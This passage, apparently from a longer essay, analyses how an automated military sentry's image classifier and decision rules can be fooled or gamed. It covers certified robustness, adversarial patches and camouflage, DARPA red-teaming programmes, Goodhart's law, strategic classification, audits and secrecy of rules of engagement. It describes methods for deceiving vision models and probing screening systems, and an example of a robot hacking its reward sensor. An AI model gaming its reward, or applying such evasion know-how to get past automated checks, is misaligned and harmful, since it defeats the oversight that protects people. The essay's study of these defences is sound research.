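The proof depends on the overlap between two clouds of noisy pictures, one around the original and one around the altered version. If the alteration's size r is small compared with σ, most pictures in one cloud could just as well have come from the other, so the winning label's probability can't fall much. At worst it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), while the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). These worst-case probabilities are equal when r = R. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An alteration of that size could at worst give both labels a probability of one half.

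The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has about 150,000 values, so a change of size 0.64 spread evenly over them would shift each by less than half a brightness step. Repainting an area of 50 by 50 pixels, with each of its 7,500 values changing by 0.5, gives a size of about 43, nearly seventy times the guaranteed radius. A full repaint of a vehicle is far outside that radius. The deployer can enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but noise hides detail, which lowers pA and the model's accuracy.

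The guarantee also covers only the stability of the label, which may be wrong. If the model labels an inflatable tank "tank", the certificate ensures that the model will keep that wrong label when the picture changes slightly.

Patches need another kind of certificate, because they change a small area by a large amount. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) masks different parts of the picture in two rounds and compares the resulting labels. When a mask covers the whole patch, the patch can't affect the label the model gives that masked picture. PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. For 62.1 percent, it could guarantee the correct label against any square patch covering up to 2 percent of the picture, wherever the opponent put it.

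Xiang and colleagues adapted the masks to detectors in *ObjectSeeker* (2022), as a defence against patches that hide an object. Performance on unattacked images fell by only about 1 percent, and the share of objects with a guarantee of detection was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than in earlier work. But masking helps much less against a pattern that covers a whole body or vehicle, because hiding the pattern also hides most of the object. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* suggests adversarial training against such patterns, but tests the patterns only on standard detectors that had not been trained this way.

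### Beyond the small change

Neither adversarial training nor smoothing specifies where a model should draw the boundary between classes for pictures that aren't close to a familiar one. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers on such pictures. They used an image generator to produce pictures on which two classifiers strongly disagreed, with one favouring "lion", say, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

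A person's choice matched the majority of the other viewers about 86 percent of the time. On pictures designed to target them, the classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. They did no better on pictures that all ten viewers agreed on. Seventeen other robust models, which the pictures were not designed to target, matched people's choices 67 percent of the time on average, and those with higher robust accuracy had no clear advantage. The pictures were artificial and allowed only two answers, so these percentages do not predict errors at a camp gate, but they do show that a model's high score on small changes is weak evidence of how it will handle large ones.

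Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. They estimate that real photographs of any one class vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways. By one measure, the pictures that an undefended network labels "cat" with more than 90 percent confidence vary in about 3,060 ways, and many of them look like noise to a person. These pictures fill so much of the space that almost any other picture is close to one of them. In a simplified model where each class is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random picture to the class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid expands from a few dimensions to all of them.

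This account describes a defect that engineers can measure and try to reduce. Across 18 networks, those with fewer dimensions per class were more robust, as the theory predicts. But even the most robust networks had far more dimensions per class than real photographs do.

### Abstaining and adding sensors

An agent could decline to judge pictures that are too unfamiliar. The model's confidence is a poor guide to unfamiliarity, so engineers can use its internal features instead. They average the features of the training pictures in each class, then measure how far a new picture's features are from the nearest average. If they set the distance limit so that 99 percent of ordinary vehicles pass, an automated sentry that sees 200 vehicles a day will refer about two ordinary ones to a soldier, along with anything very strange.

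Having an agent abstain when an input looks unfamiliar works best on accidental cases, such as a vehicle type missing from the training data. An opponent who knows about the check can search for a disguise that fools the model but stays close to familiar examples, and a good decoy looks familiar anyway. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. The deployer must also decide what happens when the agent abstains. If an automated sentry holds its fire when unsure, the attacker only needs to look strange. If it calls a soldier, the attacker can keep sending odd-looking vehicles until the soldiers stop paying attention.

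Extra sensors make deception harder in another way, because a printed pattern that fools a camera does not change a radar echo. Suppose one form of camouflage hides a truck from the camera half the time and another hides it from the thermal sensor one time in five. If the two succeed or fail independently, both will work at once only one time in ten. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, likewise suggest that combining several imperfect measures of a goal could make them more reliable, though their mathematics does not include opponents. But an opponent can deliberately make the sensors fail together. Smoke may block several at once, and a heated dummy tank gives the camera and the thermal sensor matching false evidence.

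How much extra sensors help depends on how the agent combines them. If it fires only when the camera and thermal sensor both detect a tank, a decoy has to fool both, but a real tank can escape by hiding from one. If it fires when either detects a tank, a decoy has to fool only one, but a real tank has to hide from both. With three sensors and a majority rule, the opponent has to fool two either to hide a tank or to fake one, which makes both harder. This assumes that the agent classifies each sensor's data separately. If it feeds all the data into one trained model, a strong enough false signal from one sensor may outweigh the others.

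### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on these problems. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency's description of the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). In it, DARPA called the field "increasingly pessimistic" and warned that effective defences might be much harder to develop than new attacks. Existing defences tended to stop only particular attacks, so DARPA wanted defences against broad categories of attack.

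Most of the results listed on DARPA's *GARD* page are testing tools. They include Armory, a platform for running defences against known attacks and then changing the scenario, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches used against detectors. GARD's manager told MeriTalk that the approach was similar to cryptography, where inviting people to attack a system had improved the technology. By March 2024, DARPA had passed defensive technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The public list includes no figure for how much harder any military system became to deceive.

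DARPA's second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), addresses that question by forming a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous vehicles and drones. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers usually test attacks in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, so the real risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a two-year plan, with nine months of exercises on ground vehicles and then similar ones on drones. The ground vehicles combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told applicants that the red team would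 have to consider effects on more than one sensor.

SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. This limits how much a better model can help the deployer. An opponent weighing p · G against C will choose whichever deception gives him the best return. If adversarial training makes printed patterns too unreliable, he can use an inflatable tank or a copied transponder code instead.

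## The case that any fixed rule will be gamed

Even if the sentry at the camp gate never misread a marking, a transponder code or a movement, a truck with a painted red cross and a copied code would still get past it. Some economists and computer scientists think this is a deeper problem than misreading cues, because a stable rule that rewards a cue gives people a reason to produce it.

### Goodhart's law

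*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how several central banks tried to control inflation in the early 1970s by setting a target for a measure that had kept a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

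In the sentry's case, the measure is the cue, a red cross. Before the army installs the sentry, a red cross is good evidence of an ambulance, partly because other drivers gain little by displaying one. Once the sentry is in place, a red cross gets a vehicle past the gate, so other drivers have a reason to display one.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal. In the regressional variant, the measure contains noise, so picking the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the extremal variant, selection leads to unfamiliar conditions, such as winds too strong for the gauge that measures them. In the causal variant, the person in charge breaks the link between measure and goal by acting on the measure, like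 a teacher who raises test marks without teaching anything. In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals breaks that link.

Chance errors alone don't always make a measure useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They then select ever higher values of M and look at what happens to G. If both G and ξ follow bell curves, the measure loses its value only very slowly. If extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal, selecting harder can make the outcome worse. By their estimate, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal is then safe for picking the top 14 percent of options, but picking the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case, in which the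 measure becomes uninformative among the highest scores but the goal keeps improving anyway.

These results treat ξ as a product of chance, but an opponent chooses it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an opponent who acts first, knowing which measure the other side will later use. An opponent facing the sentry might add paint and a copied code, which raise M and leave G unchanged. The paint is of no use to him until the sentry starts selecting on it. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

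An opponent can game a rule without faking a cue. Some electricity markets set prices with a program whose criteria everyone knows. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes how an owner of power plants or lines can schedule maintenance so that the program produces prices in the owner's favour, as the energy company Enron did legally. The plants really were out of service, so a more accurate sensor would have reported the same thing. Manheim adds that where nobody can fabricate evidence, hiding some of the true evidence can have a similar effect.

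Thomas and Uminsky describe how English hospitals responded in the 2000s to a target for emergency department waiting times. Some made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90 percent of patients seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey said they had been. Thomas and Uminsky conclude that gaming is almost inevitable when a measure has too much power. Their cases show that gaming is common and takes many forms. But they collected only cases where measures had failed, so we can't infer from them how often measures fail.

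### Strategic classification

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who change their features in response to the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its standard model. The paper begins with a finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose pupils, but parents who heard about it could fill an attic with unread books.

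The model is a game with two moves. First, the deployer commits to a rule f and publishes it. The rule gives each party a value of +1 if it accepts the party and −1 if it rejects it. Each party then moves from its true position x to the position u that maximises

f(u) − c(x, u)

where c(x, u) is the cost of moving from x to u. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, the difference between +1 and −1. A party that the rule would reject therefore moves if it can reach an accepted position for less than 2, and otherwise stays where it is. The deployer wants the rule to judge each party correctly by its original position.

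Suppose a deployer uses a single score to decide which parties to accept, and wants to accept those with a true score of at least 5. Faking each extra point takes one unit of effort, lowering the score takes none, and acceptance is worth two units. If the deployer sets the cut-off at 5, any party with a true score above 3 will find it worthwhile to reach it, so the rule admits many parties it should reject. If the deployer raises the cut-off to 7, only parties above 5 will find it worthwhile. The rule is then accurate except for a party at exactly 5, which deserves acceptance but would spend as much effort as acceptance is worth.

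However, the deserving now have to make an effort to qualify. A party with a true score of 5.5 used to qualify without any, but must now raise its apparent score by 1.5 points to look like a 7. The table shows an example with 100 deserving parties, whose true scores are spread evenly between 5 and 9, and 100 undeserving ones, spread evenly between 1 and 5.

| Cut-off | Undeserving parties admitted | Average cost to a deserving party |
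|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.5 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost in the last column the social burden. They proved, for a broad class of costs, that raising the cut-off above the level that would be best without gaming increases the social burden whenever it makes the rule more accurate against gaming. The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. In the example above, each point might cost a small charity 2 because it has less equipment. With a cut-off of 7, its ambulance at 5.5 would have to spend 3 for a benefit of 2, so it would not try, and the sentry would treat a real ambulance as a threat. Milli and colleagues suggest that a deployer who cares about the parties should often settle for a cut-off between the one that is best without gaming and the one that is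 most accurate against it.

The model supports the claim that any fixed rule will be gamed, but weakens it as an objection to fixed rules. With a cut-off of 7, every deserving party below 7 inflates its score, yet the rule still sorts the parties correctly. A published rule can therefore work if the deployer allows for this inflation.

Hardt and colleagues showed how to find nearly the best fixed rule when the cost of a move depends only on the costs of its start and end points. Going from 50 books to 100, for instance, costs the price of 50 books. The deployer then needs only a cut-off on how expensive a position is to reach, and can use past examples to set it. For costs in general, finding a near-best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. The researchers also tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate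 of what it would cost spammers to change their messages. It was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming and the estimate had sizeable errors.

A deployer facing an enemy may have no estimate of how far parties can shift their scores. If the deployer sets a cut-off of 7 on the assumption that they can add 2 points, but they can add 3, the rule will admit everyone with a true score above 4. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a deployer who knows neither the parties' true features nor their costs, and adjusts the rule over many rounds as they respond. This suits a spam filter, which handles many messages and can make some mistakes while it learns, but at the camp gate a single mistake may let in a truck bomb.

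### A marker that anyone can copy

Raising the cut-off works only if the cue can take higher values. A credit score can go from 5 to 7, but a vehicle either carries a marker or doesn't. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, proved that no cut-off separates honest parties from everyone else when the honest parties already show the cue's maximum value and everyone else has the means to copy it.

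Suppose one hundred vehicles use a road. Ten are ambulances with a marker, and the other ninety are military vehicles without one. At first, every marked vehicle is an ambulance. If thirty military vehicles copy the marker, only 25 percent of marked vehicles are ambulances. If all ninety copy it, the figure falls to 10 percent, the same as for all vehicles on the road. The sentry can then spare every vehicle or fire on every vehicle, but it can't use the marker to tell them apart.

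The deployer can, however, make copying unprofitable. Suppose that getting through is worth 10 to a military vehicle, copying the marker costs 1, and soldiers stop and inspect a fraction a of marked vehicles. An inspection always exposes a copy. The vehicle then loses the gain of 10 and suffers a penalty of 20. Its expected profit from copying is

10(1 − a) − 20a − 1 = 9 − 30a

This falls to zero at a = 0.3, so copying is no longer worthwhile once the soldiers check more than 30 percent of marked vehicles. Without the penalty, the profit is 9 − 10a, and they would have to check more than 90 percent to deter copying. The penalty greatly reduces the checking needed, which is one reason many lawyers want to punish the use of false markers.

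### An agent with one corruptible source

Learning from results may not solve this problem, because an opponent may also be able to corrupt the information the agent learns from. If vehicles with red crosses keep turning out to be hostile, the sentry could stop trusting the red cross, but it first has to find out what the vehicles were.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied the problem in agents that learn by reinforcement, which means that they try actions and come to prefer those that earn a higher reward. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Everitt and colleagues separate the true reward Ṙ(s) in a situation s from the reward R̂(s) that the agent observes:

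R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s stands for whatever corruption occurs in situation s. In the shower, C_s turns any true reward into the maximum. If there is no corruption, C_s leaves the reward unchanged.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if observed rewards can be corrupted in any way at all, no agent can learn the true reward from them. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, but the corruption also changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards over t steps add up to t across the two, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. In the worst case, any agent falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst agent does.

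The same argument applies to a sentry that learns from a single informant, who reports after each decision whether the vehicle was really medical. The informant will report that vehicles with red crosses are medical if they are ambulances and the informant is honest, but also if they carry weapons and the informant works for the enemy. Because the reports are the same in both cases, a thousand more would not help the sentry work out which case it is in.

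Telling the agent that corruption is rare doesn't help much. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which at most two situations were corrupt and the agent used the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. The agent could still end up with nearly the worst possible result, because it settled on the situation that looked best, which could be a corrupt one.

Independent sources do help. Suppose the reward can be 0 or 1 in the kitchen and in the shower, and the robot knows that at most one of these rooms distorts its readings. If it can observe only the reward of the room it is in, and it reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, either reading could be false. If the robot can instead learn the rewards of both rooms from either room, perhaps from a person's description, it can compare what it learns in each place. When the two readings of a room's reward match, they must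 be right, because they could be false only if both rooms distorted readings.

If the two answers had differed, the robot would have needed a third. If up to k sources may be corrupt, a majority among more than 2k sources is always right, so the agent needs three sources to guard against one corrupt source and five to guard against two. A single source that the designers know to be safe is also enough. Everitt and colleagues propose another partial remedy, in which the agent chooses at random among promising options. This is related to the randomised rules that some supporters of secrecy favour.

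The guarantee depends on knowing k. That assumption is more reasonable for faulty sensors than for an enemy, who may corrupt several sources at once. If a camera reports a tank that may be a dummy, an informant in the village where the dummy was supposedly built is a better second source than another camera.

### Costly signalling

An opponent won't fake a cue if he would lose more than he could gain by it. Biologists have long debated whether this is why animals' signals are honest. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that features such as a peacock's tail are reliable signs of quality because they burden their owner. This idea, the handicap principle, became the best-known version of costly signalling theory, which attributes the honesty of signals to the burden they place on the signaller.

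Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call the principle erroneous. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, analysed a broad class of mathematical models in which a signaller wants something from a receiver who cannot see the signaller's quality. They found that whether honesty lasts depends on how the signaller's costs and benefits would change if it sent a different signal, not on how much the honest signal costs. An honest signal can cost nothing, or even benefit the signaller directly, as long as the signaller would not gain by exaggerating. They add that a model by Alan Grafen, which many biologists took as proof of the handicap principle, also depends on signallers of different quality facing different costs. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports an experiment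 with human participants that compared the two explanations and supported the trade-off account.

An expensive cue is not enough to separate an ambulance from an arms carrier. If safe passage is worth 10 to each, both will show a cue that costs them 8, and the deployer will have made both poorer without learning anything. Neither will show a cue that costs them 12. If the cue costs the ambulance 1 and the arms carrier 12, only the ambulance will show it.

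Designers should therefore look for cues that are easy for the honest party to give because of what it already is or does. An ambulance could easily drive with its load bay open to view, but an arms carrier that did the same would have to leave its weapons behind or hide them very well. A painted cross, by contrast, costs either vehicle the same few dollars. The two vehicles may also gain different amounts from getting through. If the arms carrier gains 50 by getting through, it will still fake a cue that loses it 12.

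### When the cue is part of the value

Some cues are hard to game because producing them achieves what the deployer wanted. If the sentry's task is to stop vehicles from ramming the gate, and it fires only on those that cross a line 200 metres away, a driver who wants to look harmless has to stop at the line, and he can't ram the gate while he is stopped there. Similarly, a borrower who pays off old debts to impress a lender also ends up owing less.

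Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model separates improvement, which changes a party's true features, from gaming, which changes only what the deployer observes. In their simulations, checks were most valuable when faking a feature did nothing to make a party better qualified. The benefit of checking fell towards zero as faking did more to make parties qualified.

Few cues capture a whole value, though. A driver who stops at the line may start moving again, and a truck carrying a missile can attack without reaching the gate. If the deployer wants to protect the camp from every kind of attack, stopping at the line is again only a sign of harmlessness.

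### When checks are credible

The last way to escape gaming is to check the cues, as in the marker example. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti illustrate the effect with a loan applicant who needs one more point to qualify. She can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate her income for 0.3, or overstate her assets for 0.2. If she is caught faking, she loses 2, which includes the loan's value and a penalty. If the lender checks 5 percent of claims, the risk adds 0.1 to the cost of each fake, and overstating her assets is still the cheapest option at 0.3. If it checks 40 percent, the risk adds 0.8, which raises the cost of the fakes to 1.0 and 1.1, so she earns the credential instead. Checking 20 percent would have been just enough to remove the advantage of faking.

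The applicant, her costs and the scoring rule are the same in both cases. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that whether a feature can be gamed depends as much on the institution's checks as on the feature. This is a serious objection to the claim that any fixed rule will be gamed, because it means a lender can keep a useful but easily faked feature in a published rule.

Checks deter copying only if people believe they will happen. Once copying is no longer worthwhile, every marked vehicle on the road is a real ambulance, and the inspections find nothing. A commander short of soldiers will be tempted to end them, and copying will then become worthwhile again. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti avoid this problem by assuming that the deployer commits to a rate of checking and that everyone knows it. In practice, the soldiers have to keep stopping real ambulances to deter false ones.

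Inspectors should stop no more marked vehicles than deterrence requires, because they make mistakes too. If they wrongly condemn one real ambulance in twenty that they inspect, checking 30 percent of marked vehicles will condemn 1.5 percent of real ambulances. Checking all of them will condemn 5 percent without deterring anyone else. If checks are frequent and unreliable enough, honest crews may stop using the marker.

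The deployer also has to deter every profitable kind of faking at once, because a driver who finds the marker too risky to fake may copy a transponder code instead. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that choosing which cues to check is NP-hard when there are many cues, opponents differ in which combinations they can fake, and the number of inspections is capped. The problem is manageable when there are only a few cues, as with the sentry's three. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) found that the best checking policy is simple when everyone who meets a threshold qualifies, but that a good policy is much harder to find when parties compete for a limited number of places. The sentry's problem is the simpler kind, since one ambulance qualifying doesn't stop another from qualifying.

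A bigger obstacle in war is the size of the stakes. With a gain G, a copying cost C and a penalty F, the deployer has to check a share of vehicles greater than

(G − C) / (G + F)

If destroying the camp is worth 100 to the attacker instead of 10, the share of vehicles that soldiers must inspect rises from 30 percent to 82.5 percent. A suicide bomber does not fear the penalty, so F is zero for him and the share rises to 99 percent. The soldiers are then inspecting almost every vehicle, and the sentry's rule about markers has very little effect.

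## The case for keeping decision criteria secret

The attackers in the last section knew which cues the sentry checks, and supporters of secrecy want to keep that from them. Suppose there are ten plausible cues for a medical vehicle, and an attacker can fake each one perfectly for $1,000. The sentry checks three of them and holds its fire if any two match. An attacker who knows which three it checks can fake two of them for $2,000 and be sure of passing. If he doesn't know, two fakes chosen at random will work one time in fifteen, and five will work half the time. To be certain, he has to spend $9,000 to fake nine.

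An attacker who guesses the criteria wrong also finds out at the gate, where he may lose the truck and the advantage of surprise. He could first send harmless vehicles with different markings, but soldiers who stop one and find a false red cross will know that someone is testing them. Probing is safer where the test looks innocent. In 2002, Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss described such an attack on airline passenger screening. A group sends its members on ordinary flights with nothing to hide, notes which ones the system selects for extra checks, and gives the real mission to someone the system ignored.

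### Why armed forces classify their rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders that tell troops when they may use force. In 2003, a British MP asked about the navy's rules for responding to suicide attacks by small boats. The minister refused to give details, saying that an enemy could learn from them what British forces were and were not allowed to do (Hansard, 2003). If a boat's crew knew how close they could get before a warship would fire, they could behave like fishermen until they reached that distance.

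*Rules of Engagement* (Phillips, 1993), a primer by a Canadian military lawyer, lists the details that would most help an adversary, including the definition of hostile intent and the responses troops may make to particular threats. According to FAS's *DoD Again Seeks FOIA Exemption for Military Tactics*, the US Defense Department has compared its rules of engagement to police techniques, which American law already lets agencies withhold.

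In 2010, US Marines in Marjah, a Taliban stronghold in southern Afghanistan, described enemies exploiting their rules of engagement. WBUR (2010) reported that the Marines could fire only at people who had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. A fighter could shoot at them, put down his weapon and walk out of the compound, and they had to let him go unless they had seen him carrying or dropping the gun. One lance corporal, whose platoon had repeatedly watched men drop guns into ditches and blend in with civilians, told the Associated Press, "They're using our rules of engagement against us." The Pulitzer Center's *The Taliban's Changing, and Deadly, Tactics* (2010) reported that by July, gunmen who knew the Marines could not shoot first were following patrols on motorcycles and waiting for a good moment to attack.

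Much of this testimony comes from soldiers who found the rules frustrating, and AP could not establish how often fighters escaped this way. It still shows why an enemy would want to know a restriction. But it does not clearly support secrecy, because commanders had already classified the details to keep them from insurgents. The fighters may have noticed that Marines did not shoot unarmed men. Secrecy has a better chance of protecting details that troops rarely reveal by their behaviour, such as how close a boat may come to a warship.

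### Tax audits, card fraud and search rankings

Civilian organisations use the same argument. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, collect many examples, although they are sceptical of most. The US tax authority scores returns to decide which to audit, and hides both the formula and the scores. If people knew that auditors concentrate on certain groups, those outside the groups could cheat with less fear. Credit card companies hide their fraud detection methods and change them often, since a thief may try to guess which amounts will attract attention. Search engines have a similar reason to hide their ranking signals, because a website owner who knew how much links counted could build a "link farm", a network of sites that exist only to link to his own.

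### The rule, its parameters and the draw

A deployer can hide the rule, its parameters or a random draw. The sentry's rule determines which cues count and how to combine them. Its parameters are numbers, such as the distance at which the sentry treats a vehicle as a threat. A random draw decides individual cases, such as which marked vehicles soldiers will search.

Armed forces often publish the general rule and hide the parameters. The US government classifies its standing rules of engagement as Secret, but one part is public, according to a US Army handbook chapter, *Rules of Engagement* (2020). That part defines hostile intent as the threat of imminent force, while separate parts on sea, air and land operations remain secret. What is classified can change, since Phillips had described the definition of hostile intent as classified. In Britain, similarly, the defence secretary publicly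 announced a change to the navy's rules for tracking Russian warships, as reported in Forces News' *Turning the tide*, but in November 2025 another defence minister declined to give details of recent amendments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Navy* (2025).

Cofone and Strandburg observe that banks and credit bureaus tell borrowers which features they consider but not the exact weights. A borrower knows that income and debts matter, but can't calculate the easiest way to gain a few points. A deployer can go further and publish the weights too, keeping only the random draw secret.

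### A small inspection game

Game theory explains why hiding only the draw can be enough. Suppose the sentry has time for one slow check on each vehicle, either testing the transponder code or scanning the load. An attacker has time to prepare one good disguise, so he either forges the code or hides his weapons from the scanner. The table gives his chance of getting through.

| Attacker's disguise | Sentry tests the code | Sentry scans the load |
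|---|---|---|
| Forges the code | 80% | 20% |
| Hides the weapons | 10% | 50% |

If the sentry always tests the code, the attacker will forge it and get through 80 percent of the time. If it always scans the load, he will hide his weapons and get through 50 percent of the time. Now suppose the sentry picks a check at random for each vehicle, testing the code 30 percent of the time and scanning the load 70 percent of the time. His chances are

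forging the code: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 percent

hiding the weapons: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 50 = 38 percent

The deployer could publish these probabilities without helping the attacker, because both disguises are equally likely to succeed. If the sentry tested the code more often, forging the code would work better than hiding the weapons, and the attacker would switch to forging. If it tested the code less often, he would hide the weapons.

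The attacker's best policy is to forge the code 40 percent of the time and hide his weapons otherwise, which gets him through 38 percent of the time whatever the sentry does. Neither side can therefore guarantee itself a better result. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a pair of policies exists for every contest between two sides with a finite number of options in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Sometimes a single option is best and no randomness is needed, but often, as here, the opponent can exploit any predictable choice.

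If the attacker learns which check his vehicle will face, he can choose his disguise to match, and his chance of success rises from 38 to 59 percent (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50). Hiding the draw therefore lowers his chance by 21 percentage points, while hiding the probabilities doesn't lower it at all.

Hiding the rule can be worth more, for as long as it lasts. If the attacker has never heard of the scanner, he will forge the code, and a sentry that always scans the load will let him through only 20 percent of the time. Once he finds out, the same sentry will let him through 50 percent of the time. If ℓ is the chance that he has already found out, he gets through

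20(1 − ℓ) + 50ℓ = 20 + 30ℓ percent of the time

This is below 38 percent when ℓ is less than 0.6. A deployer who is fairly sure the secret is safe should rely on it and always scan, but the random policy better protects one who can't tell whether it has leaked.

Randomness has limits. A 38 percent chance of getting through is still high, and an attacker who can make three independent attempts will succeed at least once about 76 percent of the time. The law may also forbid some random policies. A sentry may choose at random which check to run, but not whether to fire on a vehicle it believes is an ambulance.

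### Randomness when most people are honest

In the inspection game, every vehicle belongs to an attacker, but when honest people also respond to the rule, keeping the randomly drawn cue secret can hurt them. Suppose a real ambulance crew can show any one of ten cues, an attacker can fake only one, and the deployer doesn't know which. The sentry draws a cue at random for each vehicle. If it announces the cue as the vehicle arrives, the real crew always passes and the attacker passes one time in ten. If it keeps the cue secret, the real crew has to guess and also passes only one time in ten.

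Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, found a general version of this effect. They compared the mistakes of a deployer judging a long series of people with those of the best fixed rule. When people had to respond before the draw, the deployer inevitably made extra mistakes in proportion to the number of people. When they saw the result of the draw first, its extra mistakes per person could fall towards zero. The advantage depends on the opponent committing before the draw. An attacker who could wait down the road until the sentry asked for his one cue would always pass.

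A random rule can also remove the reason to fake anything. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a result by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg for rules based on a single score: under the best random rule, people gain nothing by changing their scores. In the last section's example, acceptance was worth two units and each faked point cost one. Suppose the deployer accepts nobody who scores below 3 and everybody who scores at least 5, and the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 to 100% between those scores. An extra point is then worth at most one unit, which is what it costs to fake. The rule admits 25 of the 100 undeserving parties, as many as a fixed cut-off of 6 would, but the deserving parties no longer have to spend anything to qualify.

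### When disclosure helps an opponent

In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) give the most detailed legal account of how disclosure can help people game a rule. Like Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, they distinguish gaming from real improvement: someone who buys carrots to impress a health insurer is gaming only if the carrots go uneaten. They consider automated rules especially easy to game because such rules are more rigid and consistent than people.

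Bambauer and Zarsky's clearest example is a set of guidelines that told American police to look for drug couriers on motorways by watching for a driver travelling alone between major cities with a single key on the key ring, fast food bags in the car and an air freshener. A drug ring that learned this list could tell its drivers to carry more keys and throw away the bags. It could also pay a petrol station to hand out free air fresheners, so that innocent drivers would match the profile too. Besides secrecy, the countermeasures they describe include adding cues, changing the rule often, introducing randomness and relying on things that are hard to change, such as the smell of the drugs. American police can make little use of secrecy or randomness, because they have to justify their searches and the constitution restricts random stops.

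Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only under certain conditions. The cue must be loosely connected to what the decision maker cares about, and people must be able to change it and expect to gain more than they lose by doing so. They must also learn something useful from the disclosure. Job applicants already know that experience matters, and a short applicant who learns that an employer prefers tall people can't become taller. Complex rules are harder to game because changing the result may require several coordinated changes. Some responses to disclosure are also real improvements rather than gaming.

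These conditions weaken the case for secrecy more in lending than at the camp gate. A red cross is only loosely connected to medical work, paint is cheap, and an attacker who learns the two-out-of-three rule can easily exploit it. Cofone and Strandburg also consider falsified data a minor threat because few people can alter the databases that lenders use, but an attacker can broadcast a copied ambulance code without altering any database. Their warning about motives still applies to armies, however. Because weak cues make gaming a real danger, a decision maker can use that danger as an excuse to hide how weak the cues are instead of looking for better ones.

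### Kerckhoffs's principle

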